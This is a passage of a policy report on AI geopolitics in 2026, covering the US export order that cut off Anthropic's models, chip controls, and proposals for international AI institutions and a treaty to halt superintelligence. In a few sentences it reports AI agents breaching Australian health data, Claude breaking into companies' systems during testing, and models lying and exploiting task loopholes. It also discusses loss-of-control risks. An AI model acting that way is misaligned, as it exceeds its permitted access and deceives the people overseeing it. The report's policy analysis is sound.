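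Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. But that reasoning supports a ban on all foreign use only if the model's safeguards fail to stop such answers, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether they do. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. A week later the government lifted the controls, and customers regained access to Fable 5, but whether the order had been lawful remained unresolved.

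The US government may have used export law because it had no other quick way to act. Christakis reviews the alternatives. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and they exclude "informational materials", which might include chatbot text. The Defense Production Act is better suited to ordering production than to forbidding sales. No American agency can recall an AI model as regulators recall a drug. If Christakis is right, safety problems with American models will tend to lead to restrictions on foreigners, whether or not foreigners are the problem, because they are the people the available law covers.

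### Who lost access, and how their governments reacted

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, but some businesses had already built it into their daily work. Woodward and Rogoyski report that these businesses' systems stopped mid-task. Customers who used the models through the large cloud companies lost them at the same time, because the order applied to Anthropic itself. Most had no contractual remedy. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost access too.

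The loss of Mythos affected fewer organisations but mattered more for security. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had been using it to look for weaknesses (Fortune, 2026). The South Korean users included the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix and the state internet security agency, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum*. When South Korea's science ministry met the following Monday, officials were still trying to confirm what the United States had done.

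The order came three days before the G7 leaders met in Évian, France, and dominated their discussion of AI. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said that countries would be at fault only if they failed to learn from the episode, and that it was "never a good idea to have one option". French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if their products could be cut off. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi joined him in asking what would happen to an economy that ran on AI another government could switch off, Silicon Canals (2026) reported.

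French Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the government would adopt a model based on technology from the French company Mistral, and that the domestic intelligence agency would replace the American software firm Palantir with a French supplier (Kim, 2026, *Mythos Export Controls?*). A European Commission spokesman told Euronews that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

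Some European politicians called the order a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. Christakis, a French law professor who had also criticised the order, thinks the facts contradict this, because the administration reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily for all users, and Americans lost access too. He still considers nationality a poor test of who is dangerous, since the order didn't bar an American criminal from using the model but did bar a French engineer defending a hospital.

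### American controls on weights and chips

The United States had already written a much more systematic plan for rationing AI. The Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the diffusion rule, in its last days, in January 2025. It would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere. It also brought model weights under export control for the first time, covering closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains. Open-weight models were exempt. The restrictions on each country depended on which of three groups it was in.

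| Group | Advanced AI chips | Weights of the largest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies, such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea | No individual licence needed | Licence likely |
| Most other countries | Licence likely, up to a national limit | Licence unlikely |
| China and other countries under an American arms embargo | Licence unlikely | Licence unlikely |

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists only ten of the EU's 27 members as allies. Portugal, Poland, Switzerland and Singapore were in the middle group, where a buyer could still import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100 chips each year without a licence. That many would have been enough for a university or a small national service but far too few to train a frontier model.

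The control on weights would have made little difference to customers who buy access over the internet. The rule mainly limited how much AI a country in the middle group could run for itself. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The formal repeal came only in November 2026.

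The regulation that repealed it also introduced the restriction on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or another embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. The rule also covers chips already installed, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that data centres serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. In practice, an operator in Malaysia has to find out who owns its customers and report this to its American suppliers, even though it has already paid for the machines.

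The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. American companies in these countries can avoid the requirement if they report on their chips. This puts a Brazilian firm that wants to build its own data centre at a disadvantage against an American cloud company building in Brazil. Singapore was included in the same month that it signed the American declaration on protecting AI technology, so joining that partnership did not exempt it.

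The November rule also reopened the legal question from June. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had urged Congress to give it legal authority over remote access. The department issued the rule before Congress had finished passing such a law.

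### Chinese controls

China can also withhold AI. Herald Business describes rules from mid-2026 that stop companies from passing restricted technology to foreigners through staff sent abroad to advise or train people. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had moved its headquarters to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta, but the Chinese authorities ordered the companies to cancel the sale.

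In October 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. This is almost the opposite of the American order, which cut off a service. The draft exempts open-source technology already public and offers simpler licensing for future open-source exports. A country that runs Chinese open-weight models on its own machines could keep using the copies it has, but a later model could need Beijing's approval.

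### Companies that limit access themselves

A company can refuse customers without a government order. In April, Anthropic decided on its own to keep Mythos off the market and chose which organizations would get access through Glasswing. It had good reasons, since criminals would also have wanted the model. But a bank in a country with no Glasswing member had to defend itself without a tool that foreign competitors were using, and it had nobody to appeal to.

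*What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes a case from a neighbouring industry. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones carrying explosives lost their connection on the way to Russian warships in Crimea and washed ashore. The drones relied on Starlink, a satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and Musk had decided not to activate it in the area. He had refused to extend the service rather than switched it off, but Ukraine could not have overruled either decision.

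In the other case, the American satellite company Planet Labs restricted access to its images at the White House's request. In 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, it announced that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding region indefinitely, and it releases them only case by case. A government request can have the same effect as an order, but it leaves foreign customers with no legal decision to challenge.

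Gupta also warns of a "soft kill switch", in which a provider slows its responses, lowers a model's accuracy or quietly replaces the model with an older version. She gives no example of a provider doing this to a foreign government. A customer would need to test the service regularly to notice, because ordinary congestion and routine updates look much the same from outside.

### How control becomes leverage

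In their theory of weaponised interdependence, Farrell and Newman argue that networks tend to grow around a few hubs because each newcomer gains most by joining where everyone else already is. A government can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over the hub and officials able to use that authority. Most international banks, for example, send each other payment instructions through SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative. In 2012 an EU regulation, adopted under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect many Iranian banks, which then lost most of their ability to do business abroad.

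Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the hubs in AI are a handful of models and the clouds that run them. Before June 2026, the United States had authority over the companies, but it was unclear whether it had a legal tool to stop a model already on sale. Lutnick's letter provided such a tool, or at least one that a company would obey immediately.

The June decision also fits the theory less well because Farrell and Newman wrote about coercion, and Washington demanded nothing from France or Canada in return for Fable 5. A smaller decision a few days earlier seems closer to what they described. The White House told Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, from Mythos because of alleged ties to China, and Anthropic complied immediately, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, which summarises a WIRED investigation. SK Telecom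 denied having such ties. No other Glasswing member had to lose access, and the South Korean government would have found it much harder to rally other countries against this decision than against the June one.

This selective control makes threats credible because a government can use it without hurting its own companies much. It also lets the government attach conditions to access. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. In June, the exemptions for trusted partners showed that Washington could restore access to some customers and leave others waiting.

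Cutting off access costs American developers business, however, because they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and customers who no longer trust a supplier look for another. CEPA, a Washington think tank, observed that Chinese competitors gained ground while the models were offline. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that coercion drives customers away, and does so faster each time a government repeats it. A threat therefore works best when the supplier rarely has to carry it out, which is a reason to expect more pressure like that in the SK Telecom case and few worldwide shutdowns.

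### Was June an aberration?

Much about the episode was specific to Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop working with it, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled it a supply chain risk, as MeriTalk reported. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. The outage lasted 18 days, and both the company and the administration wanted it to end quickly.

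Later events suggest that the government was already building more lasting controls. OpenAI had no feud with the Pentagon, but on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, it limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). In early August the administration reportedly completed a framework for reviewing frontier models but refused to publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

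A sudden worldwide withdrawal may well be a one-off, but government approval before release has become normal. Approval matters more to dependent states because its effects are less visible. A foreign hospital notices when a model it uses disappears, but it may never learn that an American competitor has had a better one for months. Foreign governments also have less to protest about, since they have not lost access to a model they already had.

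### The lesson of the encryption controls

The history of encryption controls gives another reason not to worry about being cut off. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, while letting Americans use it freely. Researchers published the methods, programmers shared free software that used them, and American companies complained about losing foreign sales. The government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. If controls on software always leak, a country cut off from a frontier model could wait for the controls to fail.

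The comparison with encryption software suits open-weight models well, since nobody can recall the copies, but it suits closed models poorly. Encryption software was small and ran on an ordinary computer, so one leak was enough to spread it worldwide. Users of a closed model never receive a copy that could leak, and even a thief who stole the weights would need expensive hardware to run them. The developer of the open-weight Kimi K3, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Tech Policy Press adds that courts and officials in the 1990s were arguing about the transfer of a particular piece of code from one person to another, while the June order applied to a service that anyone could use at any time.

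Woodward and Rogoyski accept that model controls may eventually fail but argue that they fail slowly. The encryption controls took most of a decade to collapse, and in the meantime American companies sold foreign customers deliberately weakened versions of their products. In AI, a one-year delay can be the difference between a model that struggles with a simulated network attack and one that completes it.

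Leaks in access controls also help criminals more than institutions that follow the law. A criminal can open an account under a false name or strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, while a hospital or ministry has to buy legally from a supplier under contract. Controls that fail to stop attackers can therefore still keep the best tools from the people defending against them.

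## The case for a worldwide agreement

A government can regulate the AI that its hospitals buy, but it cannot stop someone abroad from training a dangerous model or using one to attack those hospitals. Supporters of a worldwide agreement conclude that AI will be safe only when the United States and China accept limits too.

Supporters of a worldwide agreement disagree about how much it should require. Some want an international institution that sets standards, checks whether companies meet them and calls governments together when models become dangerous. Others want a treaty that stops every country from building more capable general-purpose models until researchers know how to control them.

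### Why careful countries cannot manage alone

The argument starts with competition, because a company that slowed down by itself would only let its rivals pass. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing the automation of AI research, according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They did not ask for a pause, but they want governments to be able to slow the work if it becomes necessary. They fear that AI will soon do much of the work of designing the next AI, and that new models will then arrive faster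 than people can learn to control them.

A country that pauses AI development alone gives its rivals time to catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, a developer in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The four researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about AI that people cannot control.

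This reasoning applies to dangers from the most capable models but is much weaker for everyday harms. A government whose welfare algorithm treats people unfairly, for example, can fix it without China's agreement.

### The Call for Control

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched the best-known proposal for an institution at the UN on 21 September 2026. Their short statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. It calls on governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations. It also calls on UN members to build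 on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The Call is cautiously worded. It directs its demand for mandatory tests at companies, although only a government can make a test mandatory. Hindustan Times (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Governments would have to negotiate all of that.

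According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons. IAEA inspectors may enter nuclear sites under agreements that governments have accepted, but the Call that Støre signed does not mention a right of entry. It is also unclear whether inspectors could check AI as they check uranium, and the IAEA's record is mixed.

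The Call asks for less than a petition that circulated a year earlier. That petition, signed in September 2025 by more than 200 public figures, including former leaders and Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). With less than a month left, governments have not reached such an agreement.

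Twenty-two leaders signed the Call at its launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Most of the signatories are European, including Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and all the Nordic countries except Sweden. Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Turkey, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates also signed.

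Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the OpenAI agents' breach of his country's health data at the General Assembly. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* also reports that Anthropic's Claude broke into three companies' systems during testing after a configuration error gave it internet access.

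The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and neither did India, Japan, Brazil or South Korea. The United States and China are the two producer states, Britain has the best-known government testing institute, and France is home to Mistral. According to a Politico report carried by the Armenian site Mitk, a person familiar with the British government's thinking said it wanted more cooperation but feared that signing formal agreements at this stage would alienate the White House.

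On 9 November, President Macron presented France's own text, the Paris Call for AI Safety, at a video meeting with about fifty political leaders, researchers and company heads. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, so France was the only one of the six that had not signed the September statement. Seven companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose known risks and provide a way to interrupt their models. A public directory would collect evaluation results that are safe to publish. The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties.

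The Paris meeting attracted people the September launch had not, including the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the British and Japanese prime ministers, but none of the three governments signed. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. The superpowers and their closest allies may be willing to discuss common standards, but they have not yet accepted any duty to follow them.

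### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to bring the superpowers into an agreement through the G20, whose presidency it takes over in December 2026. It will host the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027, where Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact". He has presented Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026).

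Burnham set out the content at the end of November. He told members of parliament that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself with little or no human direction. He asked for agreement on four guardrails, listed in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
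3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third guardrails resemble the demands in the Call and would be fairly easy to turn into rules. The first describes a result that nobody yet knows how to guarantee, and the fourth is an aspiration that no inspector could test. Burnham's list includes no capability thresholds or new institution. The British AI Security Institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and these proposals may make the plan more precise.

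The diplomacy will be difficult because the American and Chinese governments would both have to agree, along with an industry that can rival states in power, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. Few people know what form the compact will take. Burnham will probably avoid any major move in Miami and start private talks instead. The analysis compares his plan to Gordon Brown's in 2009, when Britain last chaired the G20 and Brown persuaded rich countries to strengthen financial regulation. Brown had the advantage that the financial crisis had already hurt every country in the talks.

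The G20 has also just moved in the opposite direction. Shortly before Xi's September visit to Washington, its representatives, including those of China, Russia and Britain, unanimously endorsed a set of American guidelines called the Carolina Principles. According to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, the guidelines call for regulating AI sector by sector, considering the cost of delaying new products, and avoiding new regulatory bodies for AI. Trump wants the G20 leaders to adopt them formally in December.

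The principles are not binding. The leaders of four G20 members, Australia, Canada, Germany and Turkey, signed the Call for Control within weeks of the endorsement. Still, a government that opposes an international AI institution can now quote a text that every G20 member has accepted. A Manchester Compact that relied on existing testing institutes would avoid conflict with the principles.

Those institutes are vulnerable because Washington can limit their access to American models. Early access to these models is much of what Britain has to offer the rest of the world. The Politico report on Britain's position says the White House told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share models with the British until American testers had confirmed that the models posed no threat to American systems. In the same week as the UN speeches, The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership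 with US* mentioned reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute. Britain may find it hard to act as an honest broker when one of the two main parties controls what its experts can examine.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the organisation will be an independent intergovernmental body that works to make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

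Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the needs of poorer countries. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, gave the project some legitimacy by attending the signing and calling it a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. Many poorer governments care at least as much about access as about safety. Ten days earlier, at the first UN dialogue on AI governance, Guterres had asked for "locked-in access for developing countries", according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*.

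The Chinese accounts describe aims but do not mention tests, thresholds, inspections or duties for developers. Joining therefore requires little of a country. Kazakhstan belongs to the organisation and signed the Call for Control, but membership does not give it a way to check a Chinese model.

China has not ruled out stricter rules. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that Beijing does not oppose international oversight within the UN. But it suspects that American safety rules are a means of control. In the week that the G20 endorsed the Carolina Principles, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to dominate AI, and criticised Anthropic for keeping its strongest models from China. Many Europeans had voiced a similar suspicion in June. A shared institution might ease China's suspicion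 by letting Chinese experts examine the evidence for a restriction, but American officials would hesitate to show them how a dangerous model works.

### A treaty to halt the advance

Scher and his colleagues think standards and evaluations are not enough, because nobody yet knows what standard would make the most powerful AI safe. Their treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, until researchers have solved that problem.

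The proposal depends on the view that a model's behaviour emerges from its training, and that nobody can read the resulting weights well enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. Developers have not managed to prevent jailbreaks or to stop current models from lying to users and exploiting loopholes in their tasks. Scher and colleagues expect current methods to fail with a superintelligence too, when people could no longer correct the mistake. They note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and argue that governments would not accept a risk close to that in any other field. These estimates are informed guesses and experts disagree widely, so the case for the treaty depends on how much caution is justified when the probability of catastrophe is uncertain.

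Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China form an Executive Council and lead a coalition that other countries would join. The council could admit states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development, but they want it to stay small so that it can change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks.

The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could carry out smaller ones freely. The ceiling is one-hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Training two well-known open-weight models, China's DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, used four or five times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

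**Limits on chips.** The agreement would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the ceiling. A hidden cluster of the permitted size could therefore do some training that should have had approval, but it could not quickly produce a forbidden model.

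The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues concede that such bans are usually a bad idea, but defend this one because better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 240 times as much computing today, which is well above California's frontier threshold. A single invention can also speed up progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Specialised AI, such as the software in self-driving cars, would remain legal.

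Enforcement would begin with export controls on chips and chipmaking machines, aimed mainly at countries outside the treaty. Members could then use diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions. If these failed, governments could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project. Scher and colleagues compare this step to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. Some governments have used air strikes to stop nuclear projects, as Israel did against an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The UN Security Council condemned that attack. A treaty that allowed similar action against data centres would need clear rules about who judges the evidence.

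The halt has no end date and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once alignment research, the work of making AI reliably follow human intentions, had a record of success over several years. Governments might also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue development. A country that withdrew earlier would become an outsider, and the export controls mainly target outsiders. A small state that imports all its chips would therefore gain very little from its right to leave.

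Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will to adopt such a treaty, so they propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They also warn that the plan gets weaker with time. If AI can do much of the research on new AI, limits on training will no longer be enough, and governments would also have to restrict how people use existing models. A year after the draft was published in 2025, more than 1,100 people inside the industry were worried enough about this prospect to ask for help.

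### What each design would mean for a small state

| | Institution (the Call for Control) | Treaty (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What it would forbid | Nothing yet; companies would have to test models before release if governments made the tests mandatory | Training above 10²⁴ operations, research that advances general-purpose AI, and large groups of chips outside monitored sites |
| Who would decide | UN members, under rules they have still to negotiate | The United States and China at first |
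| What a small state gains | Incident reports, access to evaluators, a seat in the discussions | Protection from superintelligence, and possibly access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses |
| What it gives up | Very little | The chance to build a frontier model, control over its larger computing sites, some academic research and the benefits of stronger AI |

Estonia, which signed the Call, has no frontier developer, so mandatory tests would apply to companies elsewhere, and Estonian officials would learn more about the models that Estonians use. Under the treaty, by contrast, Estonian universities would lose some of their AI research. The government could still run an open-weight model itself, but a model as large as Kimi K3 needs far more than 16 chips, so the government would have to run it at a site open to inspectors.

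The treaty has greater drawbacks because it is meant to prevent more. An institution like the one in the Call could discover that a model was dangerous and tell every government, but the developer's own government would still decide whether to stop the company. The treaty would stop the company before it trained the model.

A government could support both in sequence. Shared incident reports and agreed thresholds are close to the first stage that Scher and colleagues propose, and officials running such a system would learn whether stricter limits were workable. But governments might treat the first stage as a substitute for the rest. They would meet when a model crossed a threshold, but the Call does not commit them to do anything afterwards.

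### The American case against global rules

The Trump administration rejects both designs. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI and that he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, has argued this position in more detail.

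He argues mainly from consent, saying that Americans should live under rules made by the people they elect. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he told the Security Council the next day that other countries should do the same for their own citizens. No electorate could vote a global regulator out of office, and governments that censor their citizens would help to run it. At the Delhi summit in February he warned that regulation in the name of safety can centralise power and even lead to "tyrannical control", according to SITA's *Washington odmieta globálne riadenie umelej inteligencie, varuje pred „byrokratickou kontrolou“*. This is a serious objection, and Scher and colleagues partly accept it. They list authoritarian abuse among the risks of the treaty they propose, which would have governments track researchers and concentrate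 computing in places they can monitor.

A rule that delays a dangerous model for a year also delays any medicine or clean energy technology the model might have helped invent, and the patients who would have benefited never know. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the industry's version of this argument to reporters at the G20 meeting in North Carolina, urging governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm.

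Trump stresses the race with China, saying that the United States leads by a wide margin and that the country that wins in AI wins altogether. If both countries agreed to stop and China cheated, the United States could lose its lead for good. An American company would also find it harder than a Chinese one to hide a project, since it would have to worry about journalists, courts and whistleblowers.

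The administration says it is not ignoring the risks. Kratsios told the Security Council that the government works with the leading companies on testing, has set up clearing houses to coordinate fixes for software flaws, and has clarified which existing laws cover harmful uses. The Australian breach offers some support for the last point. Gina Neff, who heads a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, told Politico that it was a cybercrime against a state, not a case of a rogue agent, and that police already know how to handle such crimes.

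Supporters of a worldwide agreement have good replies to some of these objections. Kratsios's advice that each country should legislate for its own people does not help a country without AI developers. Australia can prosecute a company whose AI agents steal Australian data, but its parliament cannot order tests in San Francisco before the agents start running. Guterres likewise says that national measures are not enough for risks that cross borders.

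The United States has also shown that it will impose rules on people in other countries when it wants to. On 25 June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, urged governments at a meeting in Washington to seek "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies rather than try to control every layer of their technology at home, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). That day, Fable 5 was offline worldwide because of an American order. Countries that depend on American AI are already subject to a foreign regulator, and they have no vote in its decisions.

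Trump dismissed warnings about AI by comparing them to warnings about climate change, saying the same people had predicted that everyone would be dead in twelve years. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'* noted that scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the climate, so the comparison does not help his case. But his doubt about AI is fair in one respect, because climate scientists have decades of measurements, whereas researchers have never observed a catastrophic loss of control over AI. People who want a treaty are asking governments to accept large and certain losses to avoid a danger that nobody can measure.

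The companies' own statements are unreliable evidence. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told G7 leaders that the world needed an international forum with globally accepted standards for testing, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). At the North Carolina meeting, he supported the administration's hands-off approach. A few weeks later, he and Amodei told the Security Council that no single country should dominate AI and asked for international cooperation, as Yeni Şafak's *US rejects globalist AI controls at UN Security Council* reported. Their support for government action is notable because they profit from AI, but established companies can also gain from rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow.

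The argument about China is the hardest to answer. Scher and colleagues agree that neither government would trust the other, which is why they want inspectors inside data centres. If inspectors could reliably detect cheating, the United States would risk much less by stopping. If they could not, Trump's objection would be a decisive reason to reject the treaty, but a weaker reason to reject an institution that only shares test results and incident reports.

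It is also unclear how isolated the United States is. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's call for international cooperation. Yet the whole G20 accepted the Carolina Principles. Many governments seem willing to endorse strong language about safety at the UN and light regulation in a trade setting, and their real position will become clearer only when a proposal requires them to give something up.

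### Would a treaty keep two powers in charge?

Even people who fear AI may dislike a treaty that leaves Washington and Beijing in charge. *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026) reports that Macron told the General Assembly that nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers, and proposed that other countries pool money and computing to build open models. The MIRI draft would make that project illegal if it tried to build frontier models. American and Chinese companies would keep the powerful models they had already trained, while everyone else would have to stay below the draft's ceiling.

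The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows how long such an arrangement can last. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while the other members gave up the right to build them in return for help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would pursue disarmament. All five still have nuclear weapons more than half a century later.

The nuclear powers could go on improving their arsenals, but under the MIRI draft the United States and China would have to stop training stronger models along with everyone else. As the leaders, they would give up the most. Scher and colleagues also argue that power would be far more concentrated without a treaty, because a private company would probably build the first superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people would control it.

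The strength of this argument depends on how close superintelligence is. If it is a few years away, countries such as France and Canada have little chance of catching up first, so they would lose little from a halt. If it is many decades away, the treaty would keep them dependent on American and Chinese models for a generation to prevent a development that was still far off.

Better terms could reduce the problem. Scher and colleagues suggest that security and access to AI infrastructure might persuade countries to join, and governments could insist that the treaty make that access a right. They could also demand regular votes on whether to continue the halt. The Netherlands might get a seat on the council because it makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, but most small states have nothing comparable to offer.

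An institution modelled on the IAEA would share decisions more widely, since every UN member could take part, but the United States and China could still block penalties. When the IAEA finds that a country has broken its obligations, it reports the matter to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

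## The case for a coalition that acts without the superpowers

The United States and China can block penalties at the UN, and neither has accepted binding international limits on its frontier developers. Other countries could accept limits on dangerous AI without them, then use their combined trade to press both countries to do the same. The most ambitious plan of this kind aims to prevent superintelligence. A milder one would make companies test their models before selling them in member countries.

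### The Vassal's Wager

The ambitious plan starts from a forecast in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025). If governments do not agree on limits and AI takes over most AI research, the country with the best AI would also improve its AI fastest. Its lead would keep growing until it had a military advantage that no other country could counter. The United States and China would both foresee this and race to gain that advantage first.

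In this forecast, the race ends in one of three ways: one superpower wins and dominates the world permanently; the losing superpower attacks the leader's AI programme while it still can, starting a major war; or people lose control of the AI, which could mean human extinction.

A middle power can do little to change the outcome of the superpowers' AI race. It cannot afford to compete. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could slow the race by withholding chips or the machines that make them, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but few leaders would believe it, because AI research advances gradually, so there is no obvious moment to carry out the threat, and there is no smaller punishment to try first.

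The remaining option is to ally with one superpower and hope it wins, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the superpower has to develop superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a war with its rival, and then respect its ally's independence, which the ally would have no way to enforce. If each of these four conditions had an independent 70% chance of being met, the wager would succeed about one time in four.

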